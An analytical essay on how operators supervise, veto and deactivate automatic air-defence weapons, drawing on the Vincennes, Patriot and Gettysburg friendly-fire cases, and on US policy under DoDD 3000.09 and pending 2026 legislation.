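Bode and Watts infer that the Tor-M1 was in manual mode from Iran's claim that the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The two fly so differently that the software is unlikely to have confused them. The downing of the F-18 is the only well-documented case of automatic fire. The study also starts from disasters, so it can't show how often operators stop a bad shot in time. Its central claim seems right for crews with little time and outside information, such as the one in Tehran. An Aegis crew with a slow target and a dozen people in the room has a better chance of stopping a bad shot.

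### Measuring the human's share

The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have tried to put a number on the operator's contribution. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, they ask how well one could predict what happens to a target from the machine's output alone. If the machine's label settles the matter, the human has contributed nothing. For a weapon that labels targets, the measure is

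human share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is whether the target is engaged and Y is the system's label. H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. For an outcome that happens with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The share runs from 0, when the operator always follows the label, to 1, when the operator's choices have nothing to do with it.

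In an invented example, a system labels 20 of every 100 tracks hostile and fires at those unless the operator vetoes the shot. If the operator vetoes one in ten, the system engages 18 tracks in 100, and H(X) is about 0.68. Someone who knows the labels is uncertain only about the 20 tracks labelled hostile, so H(X|Y) is 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.09. The human share is 0.09 ÷ 0.68, or about 14%.

| Shots the operator vetoes | Human share |
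|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% |
| Half | 43% |

The measure captures an operator's influence, not the quality of their judgement. An operator who tossed a coin before each shot would veto half the shots and score 43%. A low score doesn't prove that a crew is careless, because an attentive supervisor of a very good system would have almost nothing to veto and would score close to zero.

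Douer and Meyer's weapon example compares the detection sensitivity of the operator and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from everything else. They assume that one object in five is a real target and that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has a separate source of information. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share drops below 20%, and if it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. Giving the operator the final decision then changes little, because a rational operator defers to a much better detector.

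In some configurations, the model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each shot or can only veto it, because the same information is available either way. But the model doesn't include time, so when the veto window is short, it doesn't capture the main difference between the two modes, which is whether the system fires if the operator does nothing.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in the laboratory. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, helped by a red or green light from a classification system. The researchers made the task easier for half of the students, and each student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

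| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with little ability used an accurate system. These students overruled it far too often and did worse than the system would have done alone. Across both experiments, the predicted shares correlated strongly with the measured shares and with how much the students felt they had contributed.

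The students trusted a good machine too little, which complicates the story from Patriot, where the Army's crews trusted a flawed one too much. The circumstances were very different, however. The students made a decision on every item, saw at once whether they were right, and had up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle. A Patriot crew may wait weeks for an engagement and get no feedback on its judgement until then. Still, the experiment suggests that telling operators to be more sceptical could do harm unless they also learn when the system is likely to be wrong.

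### When people make the decision

Mistakes also happen when a person makes every firing decision. The crew of the Vincennes had that arrangement in July 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter. Bode and Watts retell the case, partly from the Pentagon's investigation.

The Vincennes and a frigate, the Montgomery, were skirmishing with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47. The crew radioed warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostile intent, but the pilot was probably not listening on those channels. At 10:51 Captain Rogers decided to fire.

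Rogers did so partly because his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, and the Aegis display showed this. The mix-up seems to have started when Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. Rogers didn't know about the change, and 4474 now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft. The ship's air defence officer could have caught the mistake by checking the display, but didn't.

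The Pentagon's investigation of the case found that Aegis performed as designed but could not determine types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge that themselves. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who describe it as a case of too little trust, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The investigation is the better authority. The crew overlooked a correct altitude, but Aegis never gave them a correct identification to reject.

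Another American ship, the frigate Sides, had no Aegis system but received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. Stress probably explains part of the difference, and the investigation named it as a likely significant factor on the Vincennes. The Vincennes was also the first Aegis cruiser to go into combat, and several senior people in its combat information center were reportedly uncomfortable with their computerised jobs.

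The case is good evidence that a human decision is not necessarily safe. The crew had four minutes, far more than most vetoes allow, but they still didn't know what they were looking at and didn't check, which are failures common among supervisors. Automatic modes may not be safer in general, because two batteries running the same software with the same settings are likely to make the same mistake, while two crews with the same data can reach different conclusions, as those of the Vincennes and the Sides did.

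The shoot-down led to a seven-year research project that included an analysis of human factors. It also led to changes in the Aegis displays that removed obvious sources of error. These changes help in any mode, because a supervisor deciding whether to veto a shot needs the same facts about the track as a captain deciding whether to order one.

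## Switching it off: hold fire, standby and abort

Most air defences give a supervisor who notices a mistake several ways to stop the weapon, and crews can easily confuse them under pressure. One control may keep the system from firing at anything, while another calls off a single shot. An order to the crew might not change any setting on the machine.

### The controls, from early to late

A missile system in automatic mode fires when four conditions hold at the same moment:

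launch = automatic mode on AND launcher ready AND a track that meets the criteria AND no veto from the operator

A crew can prevent a launch by removing any one of these conditions. The table lists the main controls in roughly the order a crew could use them. Consoles differ, so the entries describe types of control rather than the switches of one weapon.

| Control | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
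|---|---|---|---|
| Change to semi-automatic mode | Console operator, usually on a watch officer's order | As fast as the operator can work the switch | Search, tracking and recommendations; the operator can still fire |
| Weapons hold | Air defence commander, or a level to which that commander delegates | As fast as every crew receives the order and acts on it | Every setting on the machine, and the right of self-defence |
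| Inhibit switch or key | Whoever holds the key or sits at the switch | At once | Search, tracking and the automatic mode |
| Launchers on standby | Battery crew, on its own officer's or the battalion's order | Depends on the launcher | Search, tracking and the automatic mode |
| Cease fire or hold fire | Any commander with authority over the firing unit | As fast as the crew hears and obeys | The automatic mode, and after "cease fire" also the missiles in flight |
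| Abort in flight | The crew that launched the missile | Within the seconds of flight that remain | The automatic mode and the other launchers |

Changing the mode is the least disruptive of these ways to stop automatic fire, because the system remains ready to fire but waits for a person before every shot. An Aegis crew gets the same effect by deactivating the doctrine statement that allows automatic fire.

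Weapons hold is an order to people, so the machine can still fire if the crew forgets to change its mode. The order also permits self-defence, so it would not have ruled out the shot that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003.

An inhibit switch cuts the connection between the computer and the weapon. Scharre saw one at the Navy's Aegis school, where the ship's weapons can't fire unless someone has inserted and turned a key. The computer can keep selecting targets while the connection is cut, so a careful crew checks those targets before turning the key to restore it.

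In US air defence, "cease fire" and "hold fire" are different orders. After "cease fire", a unit stops firing but keeps tracking the target, and missiles already in flight may still intercept it. In strict usage, a pilot who shouts "cease fire" is therefore not asking the crew to stop a missile already in flight. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if technically possible.

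An abort, which Hawley lists among a Patriot operator's options, stops only one missile. If the crew leaves the automatic mode on and the track still meets the criteria, another launcher may fire at it.

Stopping a gun does not stop the rounds it has already fired. If a Phalanx has been firing steadily at a target 2,000 m away, about 280 rounds are still in the air when the operator stops it (75 rounds a second × 3.69 seconds, the flight time for the land-based type).

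### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force. They were flying the second of a pair of Tornados back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun their descent.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew launched.

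The board named eight contributory factors, including the very broad classification criteria and the crew's training. Several others concerned IFF, which failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because a power supply had failed. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF system, the Tornado couldn't have replied in Mode 1 either.

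The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew that it had failed. That kind of power failure did not necessarily trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had found the equipment working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The aircraft returned at the published height and speed, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

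Waiting was the most useful way to stop this engagement. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board believed the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had delayed, because its flight path was changing. But a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and perhaps some of its people. The screen showed the symbol for such a missile and there was no IFF reply, so this crew had no obvious reason to take that risk.

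Someone with a better view of the airspace, perhaps at battalion headquarters, could have given the crew a reason to hold fire. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without a full link to its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The summary describes the launch as the crew's act.

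The American investigators decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that had been mislabelled. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

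In addition to the board's recommendations, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. With either measure, Main and Williams would have known that the batteries below could not recognise them.

### The US Navy F-18

Patriot had now killed two allied airmen, and Iraqi ballistic missiles were still a threat. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that commanders should have taken it out of action until they knew why it was shooting down aircraft. That would have protected the pilots but left the defended troops and bases exposed to missiles.

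Commanders chose something in between, ordering the batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the automatic mode on. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. The radar would keep searching and the computer would keep picking targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala in central Iraq in one of two F-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

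He meant to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the system already had a track that met its criteria, so it fired as soon as a launcher became available. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. As it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it searched with its own radar and found White's aircraft instead.

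US Central Command published a different version. According to its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the F-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also designated the flight path as a missile's. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. People at all three sites grew more confident because they seemed to be confirming one another. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

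Their growing confidence is understandable, but agreement between two batteries is much weaker evidence if the same cause misled both. Suppose that each battery wrongly reports a missile in one case out of 100. Both will be wrong in one case out of 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case out of 100 if the same interference always affects both.

The two versions disagree about what the operators saw and what the command centre ordered. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a theory that might reconcile them on the first point. He suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals, which produced false targets that the system then matched with real aircraft. If so, the operators would have had both a false track and a real F-18. However, Postol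 had no access to the classified evidence.

The disagreement about the order matters more here. If the command centre deliberately ordered a launch, the shot was an ordinary human mistake, and neither the standby nor the automatic mode explains much. Hawley's version is more convincing because he gives the words of the order, explains how they led to a launch, and later studied the case for the Army. Someone writing a short public summary could easily have described an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. But Central Command's version is the official one, and the command has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

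### A partial deactivation

According to Hawley, putting the launchers on standby meant that the batteries could no longer fire without a further human decision. In that sense the commanders had deactivated the batteries, but they had removed only one of the conditions for a launch.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | When a track meets the criteria | When someone then orders "ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
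| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it | No change |
| Automatic | Standby | The system selects the target but can't fire | The system fires unless an operator stops it |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system recommends the target and waits | No change |
| Semi-automatic | Standby | The system recommends the target but can't fire | The launchers are ready, and the system waits |

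An automatic system is normally ready before a target appears. In the second row, the target is already there, but the system has no launcher ready. Making the launcher ready meets the last condition for firing, so the order to do so has the same effect as an order to fire.

Standby gave the battalion the longer veto window the commanders had wanted, which lasted until someone ordered the launchers to ready. The tactical director could have used that time to question the track. He apparently didn't know, or had forgotten, that his next order would end the window.

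If the commanders had also switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers, and an operator would still have had to decide to fire. That might not have saved White, because the operators believed his aircraft was a missile.

A battalion-wide order also affects more than one weapon. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual, which describes an earlier version of the system, allowed for up to 192 missiles ready to fire. An officer who wants one launcher ready as a precaution may need a narrower order than one addressed to "your launchers".

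### Who should have aborted it

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board believed the director had enough evidence to do so after the launch.

Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged it. He also doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F-18, because they were shooting at what the system had identified as a ballistic missile.

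There was probably little time to abort. If an interceptor averaged 1,000 m/s (an invented figure), it would reach a target 20 km away in 20 seconds. The director had to learn that a missile had left, decide to stop it and get the order through to the battery's operators, who were in a different vehicle.

Hawley has the better case, unless the board had unpublished evidence about the track. There is still a stronger argument for the board than he allows. The director had not meant to fire, so he should have realised from the launch alone that something was wrong, whatever he thought of the track. But an officer who believes that a ballistic missile is about to hit his own troops will probably be glad that an interceptor is on its way. The director would have aborted it only if he doubted the track, and the reports reaching him all seemed to agree.

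Central Command didn't punish anyone. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley reports only what the board recommended, so the two accounts are consistent. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he didn't hold the young soldiers responsible.

### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It counted three friendly-fire incidents, including one in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. According to the Los Angeles Times, the aircraft was an F-16 whose pilot found a radar locked on to him south of Najaf on 24 March. He disabled the radar with a missile, and nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether the battery was about to fire.

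The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". It had done so in many training exercises too, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- The air defences lacked a shared picture. People tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but the links and software for this did not exist.
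- Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

Better IFF might have kept the Tornado from becoming a target, and a shared picture might have given somebody a reason to stop either shot. Neither would have changed the effect of "ready" on a battery in automatic mode, which was a matter of Patriot's design. The task force wanted "more operator involvement and control" in Patriot, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would have dealt with the British board's complaint about the Tornado's route.

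A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, emphasised to MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. This is true, and the Defense Science Board had written the same, but the statement leaves out the shortfall that concerned Patriot itself.

The task force expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, so crews would need to act quickly against the missiles and check each aircraft carefully. Its public summary sensibly calls for more operator control over "major system actions" but doesn't say what those actions are. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, called the unclassified findings "pretty vague". The Army's later Weapon Safe control, with its approval for each engagement, is more specific.

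### USS Gettysburg: five minutes without an order

More human control doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a mistake. On the night of 21 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at F-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* shows that the captain decided to shoot, so this was not an automatic engagement. If the weapon had been in automatic mode, the crew would have depended on the same people and radio circuits to stop it.

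Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). At 11:25 a legal officer on the strike group's staff saw signs of friendly aircraft where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the engagement, gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes.

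An immediate order might have prevented the second shot or at least led the crew to abort it. By 11:30 the order made no difference to either jet. The ship had also targeted a third F-18 but didn't fire at it, so the long silence could have had worse consequences.

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, so the ship that would normally tell the others to stop was itself making the mistake. Its watch believed they were right because they thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". They also believed that IFF and Link 16, the data link that should have shown friendly positions, were working, but both had been failing for weeks.

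According to The War Zone, people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up, and insisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. It is also a way to stop a weapon firing, but it depends on people who know each other's work, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

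It is uncertain whether anyone aborted the second missile. That December, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) wrote a year later that the missile "deactivated before impact", which could describe a human act or a failure. The jet's crew saw the rocket motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The burnout is weak evidence of an abort, since such missiles normally coast for part of their flight.

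### Three gun accidents

Writers on automatic weapons often cite three accidents with guns. The usual accounts of these are less reliable than those of the Patriot cases, and only one of the accidents clearly involved an automatic mode.

In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. By most accounts, the gun was in automatic mode. An operator who saw it turn towards a friendly ship would have had to stop it before it fired, because no one could control the rounds afterwards. Preventing the gun from firing towards known friendly ships would have protected the Missouri better than relying on an operator to stop it in time.

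In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri used its Phalanx gun to shoot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected and survived. Some accounts stress that the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, while others blame an officer for ordering fire too soon. If the order came too soon, a person released the weapon at the wrong moment and only the aiming was automatic.

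The deadliest accident happened in South Africa in October 2007, when an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during training and killed nine soldiers. Later accounts of the military inquiry point to a mechanical failure and describe the gun as operating manually, although early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault. The accident is therefore poor evidence about automatic modes, but it is relevant to stopping controls, because a switch that tells a computer not to fire may not stop a gun whose mechanism has broken. A gun also needs a physical way to cut its power or ammunition, and physical stops that keep the barrel from swinging towards its crew.

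### Designing a stop that works

The F-18 case is a strong argument for showing operators the system's state. The tactical director's display should have shown not only the mode but also that his order to make the launchers ready would cause an immediate launch at a particular track.

The same display should also show the condition of the identification equipment. Main and Williams didn't know that their IFF was silent, and the watch on the Gettysburg didn't know that their ship's IFF was unreliable. In both cases, people took the absence of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, when the cause was the equipment. But the faults on the Gettysburg came and went, and a crew that sees the same warning many times a day will learn to ignore it.

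Crews also need one unambiguous command for stopping a mistaken engagement. It should stop new launches, abort any missile in flight, and mean the same thing on every ship and in every battery. The Navy's code word for a possible friendly-fire incident, "Bittersweet", is only a warning, so someone else still has to choose among "break engage", "hold fire" and "cease fire". Nobody with the authority to make that choice on the Gettysburg made it in time that night.

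A serious objection to a single stop command that anyone can give is that a frightened sailor or a mistaken pilot could switch off the ship's defence during a real attack, with a missile seconds away. Limiting the command to one track, identified by number, would reduce this danger, but the crew of an aircraft under fire does not know its own track number. A short general stop, which ends unless an officer confirms it, might be a reasonable compromise. The right length depends on the threat, since even ten seconds is more than half the estimated veto window for Phalanx against a slower missile.

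The last rule is that no weapon should fire as a side effect of another order. The simplest way to apply it to Patriot would be to have the system switch to semi-automatic mode whenever launchers go on standby, and to require a separate action to restore automatic mode. This would delay the response by a few seconds if a real missile appeared while the launchers were on standby, and a crew might forget to restore automatic mode afterwards. The delay is acceptable for a force that has put its launchers on standby because it doesn't trust its own tracks.

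## What law and policy require of activation and deactivation

Some of these design rules are already American policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, sets requirements for how operators switch a system's functions on and off. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.)

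On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December no updated text appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine, and some of it may no longer be in force.

### The wording on supervision

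Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. It is also operator-supervised if its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The definition depends on damage and sets no minimum time for intervention. A gun that fires two seconds too long at empty sea may well meet it. If the target is an airliner, the first hit is already unacceptable, and an operator who can only cut the burst short has prevented very little. The definition is also a standard for the equipment, while the directive's rules on training address whether a tired crew would use the control in time.

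Vehicle protection systems fit the definition of an operator-supervised system least well. The crew has no time to stop a mistaken first shot and can only switch the system off before the next one. The system therefore meets the definition only if the damage from one mistaken interception is acceptable, which may be true on an empty road but not beside a column of infantry.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets does not. An Aegis system is therefore semi-autonomous when a captain orders fire at four particular tracks, but autonomous when a doctrine statement puts all cruise missiles under Auto-Special.

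The boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may still hunt the tanks one by one. Air defence has a similar problem when an operator approves fire at a raid of eight aircraft, which then scatter among returning friendly fighters.

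### Switching functions on and off

The directive has three rules for the controls and displays of these weapons:

- Trained operators must be able to understand them readily, for instance because they show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.
- They must give "transparent feedback on system status".
- They must provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

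The first rule came after the Patriot arrangement of 2003, but the arrangement would have fallen short of it if Hawley is right that the tactical director didn't expect readying the launchers to cause a launch.

The rules don't cover who may deactivate a system, how fast the control must work, or whether it must also stop missiles in flight. A weapon could comply even if its crew needed six keystrokes and a radio call to take it out of automatic mode, provided the procedure was clear.

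The directive also requires systems to complete engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If a system can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

This limit applies to each engagement, not to how long the weapon stays in automatic mode. A gun left in automatic mode for three months may finish each engagement in seconds and meet the limit every time. The limit matters more for weapons that search an area for hours. For a defensive weapon, limiting the time in automatic mode would be more useful, but the directive leaves that to commanders.

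The directive's general standard is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between the functions of one weapon. Under the directive, a careful decision to activate the automatic mode can be enough, whereas a phrase like "positive human control" would suggest that a person must act before every shot.

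### The exemption for local defence

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a system must protect either an installation with people in it or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board. The weapon need not be at the installation and can defend it through a network.

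The exemption covers only the senior review. The armed services must still test the weapon, train its operators and obtain a legal review. Officials must also document why the system qualifies before formal development and again before fielding.

The table applies the exemption to a destroyer's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, both when it fires at a missile and when it fires at boats with people on board.

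| Condition | One anti-ship missile | One crewed speedboat | Dozens of crewed boats at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can intervene | Yes, for some seconds | Yes, for some minutes | Yes, but perhaps not for each boat |
| Materiel target | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Local defence of a crewed ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |

The missile meets every condition, but the single boat raises two difficulties. "Materiel" means military equipment, which, read literally, includes an enemy boat whether or not anyone is on board. But the 2012 version of the directive instead excluded "selecting humans as targets", and a gun that selects a crewed boat comes close to doing that. The literal reading is probably stronger, because an exemption that did not cover crewed targets would not cover enemy bombers, which Aegis and Patriot are meant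 to stop.

The other difficulty is that the crew has time to assess a boat. At 40 knots, a boat covers about 20 m a second, so it would take some four and a half minutes to cross the 5,500 m that served as the veto window for missiles. In that time the crew can hail the boat, look at it through a camera and fire warning shots. They may also find out that it's a fishing boat whose skipper has his radio off, in which case there is no "attempted" attack.

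A navy that wants its guns to fire automatically at single crewed boats will therefore probably need the senior review. It can avoid the review by keeping the gun in manual mode against boats, so that an operator decides whether to fire at each one.

The directive also makes regional US commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. On a ship, a watch officer carries out that duty. If the officer switches an exempt gun to automatic because a boat is approaching, the gun may lose its exemption.

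Two related exemptions are looser. An operator-supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against materiel targets needs no senior review, even if the attack is slow. Oddly, the condition about speed disappears when no one is on board to protect. The Leonardo DRS counter-drone package for uncrewed vessels might qualify, if it has an automatic mode. The other exemption covers autonomous systems, even those without operator supervision, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Some drone jammers could fall under it.

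In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for weapons that would otherwise require it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to tell Congress about any such waiver.

### The overdue update and the defence bill

The White House memorandum suggests what an updated directive might contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for an annual review of the directive. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would cover both an operator who vetoes a shot and one who switches the system off after it has hit the wrong aircraft.

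The memorandum also says that no company may have the ability to disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that US forces depend on. If a manufacturer discovered that its software was misreading airliners, it could warn the navy but could not switch off the automatic mode itself. This restriction is sensible for a ship under attack, provided that the navy acts on the warning. It is debatable whether the rule-based software in older weapons counts as AI under the memorandum.

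The Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons for it, so Congress may learn of a change before the public does.

Lawmakers are also considering rules of their own. The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, in the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, would put the existing review process into law. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, it would also require autonomous weapons to have:

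- supervision by human operators;
- methods for intervention or termination;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a further clause against using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause repeats the directive's flexible standard, so the list above would probably have more practical effect than this clause.

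The records could help investigators establish what the system and its operators did, which is still in dispute for the F-18 shot down in 2003. The committee also wants a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses could show how often operators stop a mistaken shot in time.

None of this is law yet. The House passed a different version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Liang describes the House committee's text as less detailed. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more freedom. In the Senate, a procedural vote failed in July, and the full chamber had not taken up its committee's bill by mid-November. Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military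 Integration From NDAA*, a report about another part of the bill, described the negotiations as in the final stretch. Both versions expire if Congress doesn't enact a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Quicker approval for counter-drone weapons

The department is trying to get counter-drone weapons to its units faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of such weapons, counted from when the reviewers have the information they need. The department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* appears to reproduce, uses the slightly softer wording "generally within 10 days".

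The memo also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Hegseth then issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the changes concerned who handles the legal work. The new copy drops references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, and completed reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. Vincent mentions no change to the ten-day target.

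The department stated that the September memo doesn't change policies or procedures for the operational use of counter-drone systems. A commander may therefore receive a weapon sooner, but gets no new permission to run it in automatic mode. Commanders at home already had some freedom to respond. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on its guidance of December 2025 describes their "discretion to defend our airspace against all manner of UAS threats" (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems, or drones). That discretion doesn't determine which mode a base's weapons should be in, and Directive 3000.09 still applies.

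Faster reviews could still affect automatic modes indirectly. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that lawyers have seen before. For a gun that will fire automatically near an airport, the reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. If nobody has tested this, the reviewer has to argue that the missing result is "necessary information", while colleagues record the delay as a risk. Commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of using the weapon as well as the risk of delay, but a refusal requires more paperwork than an approval.

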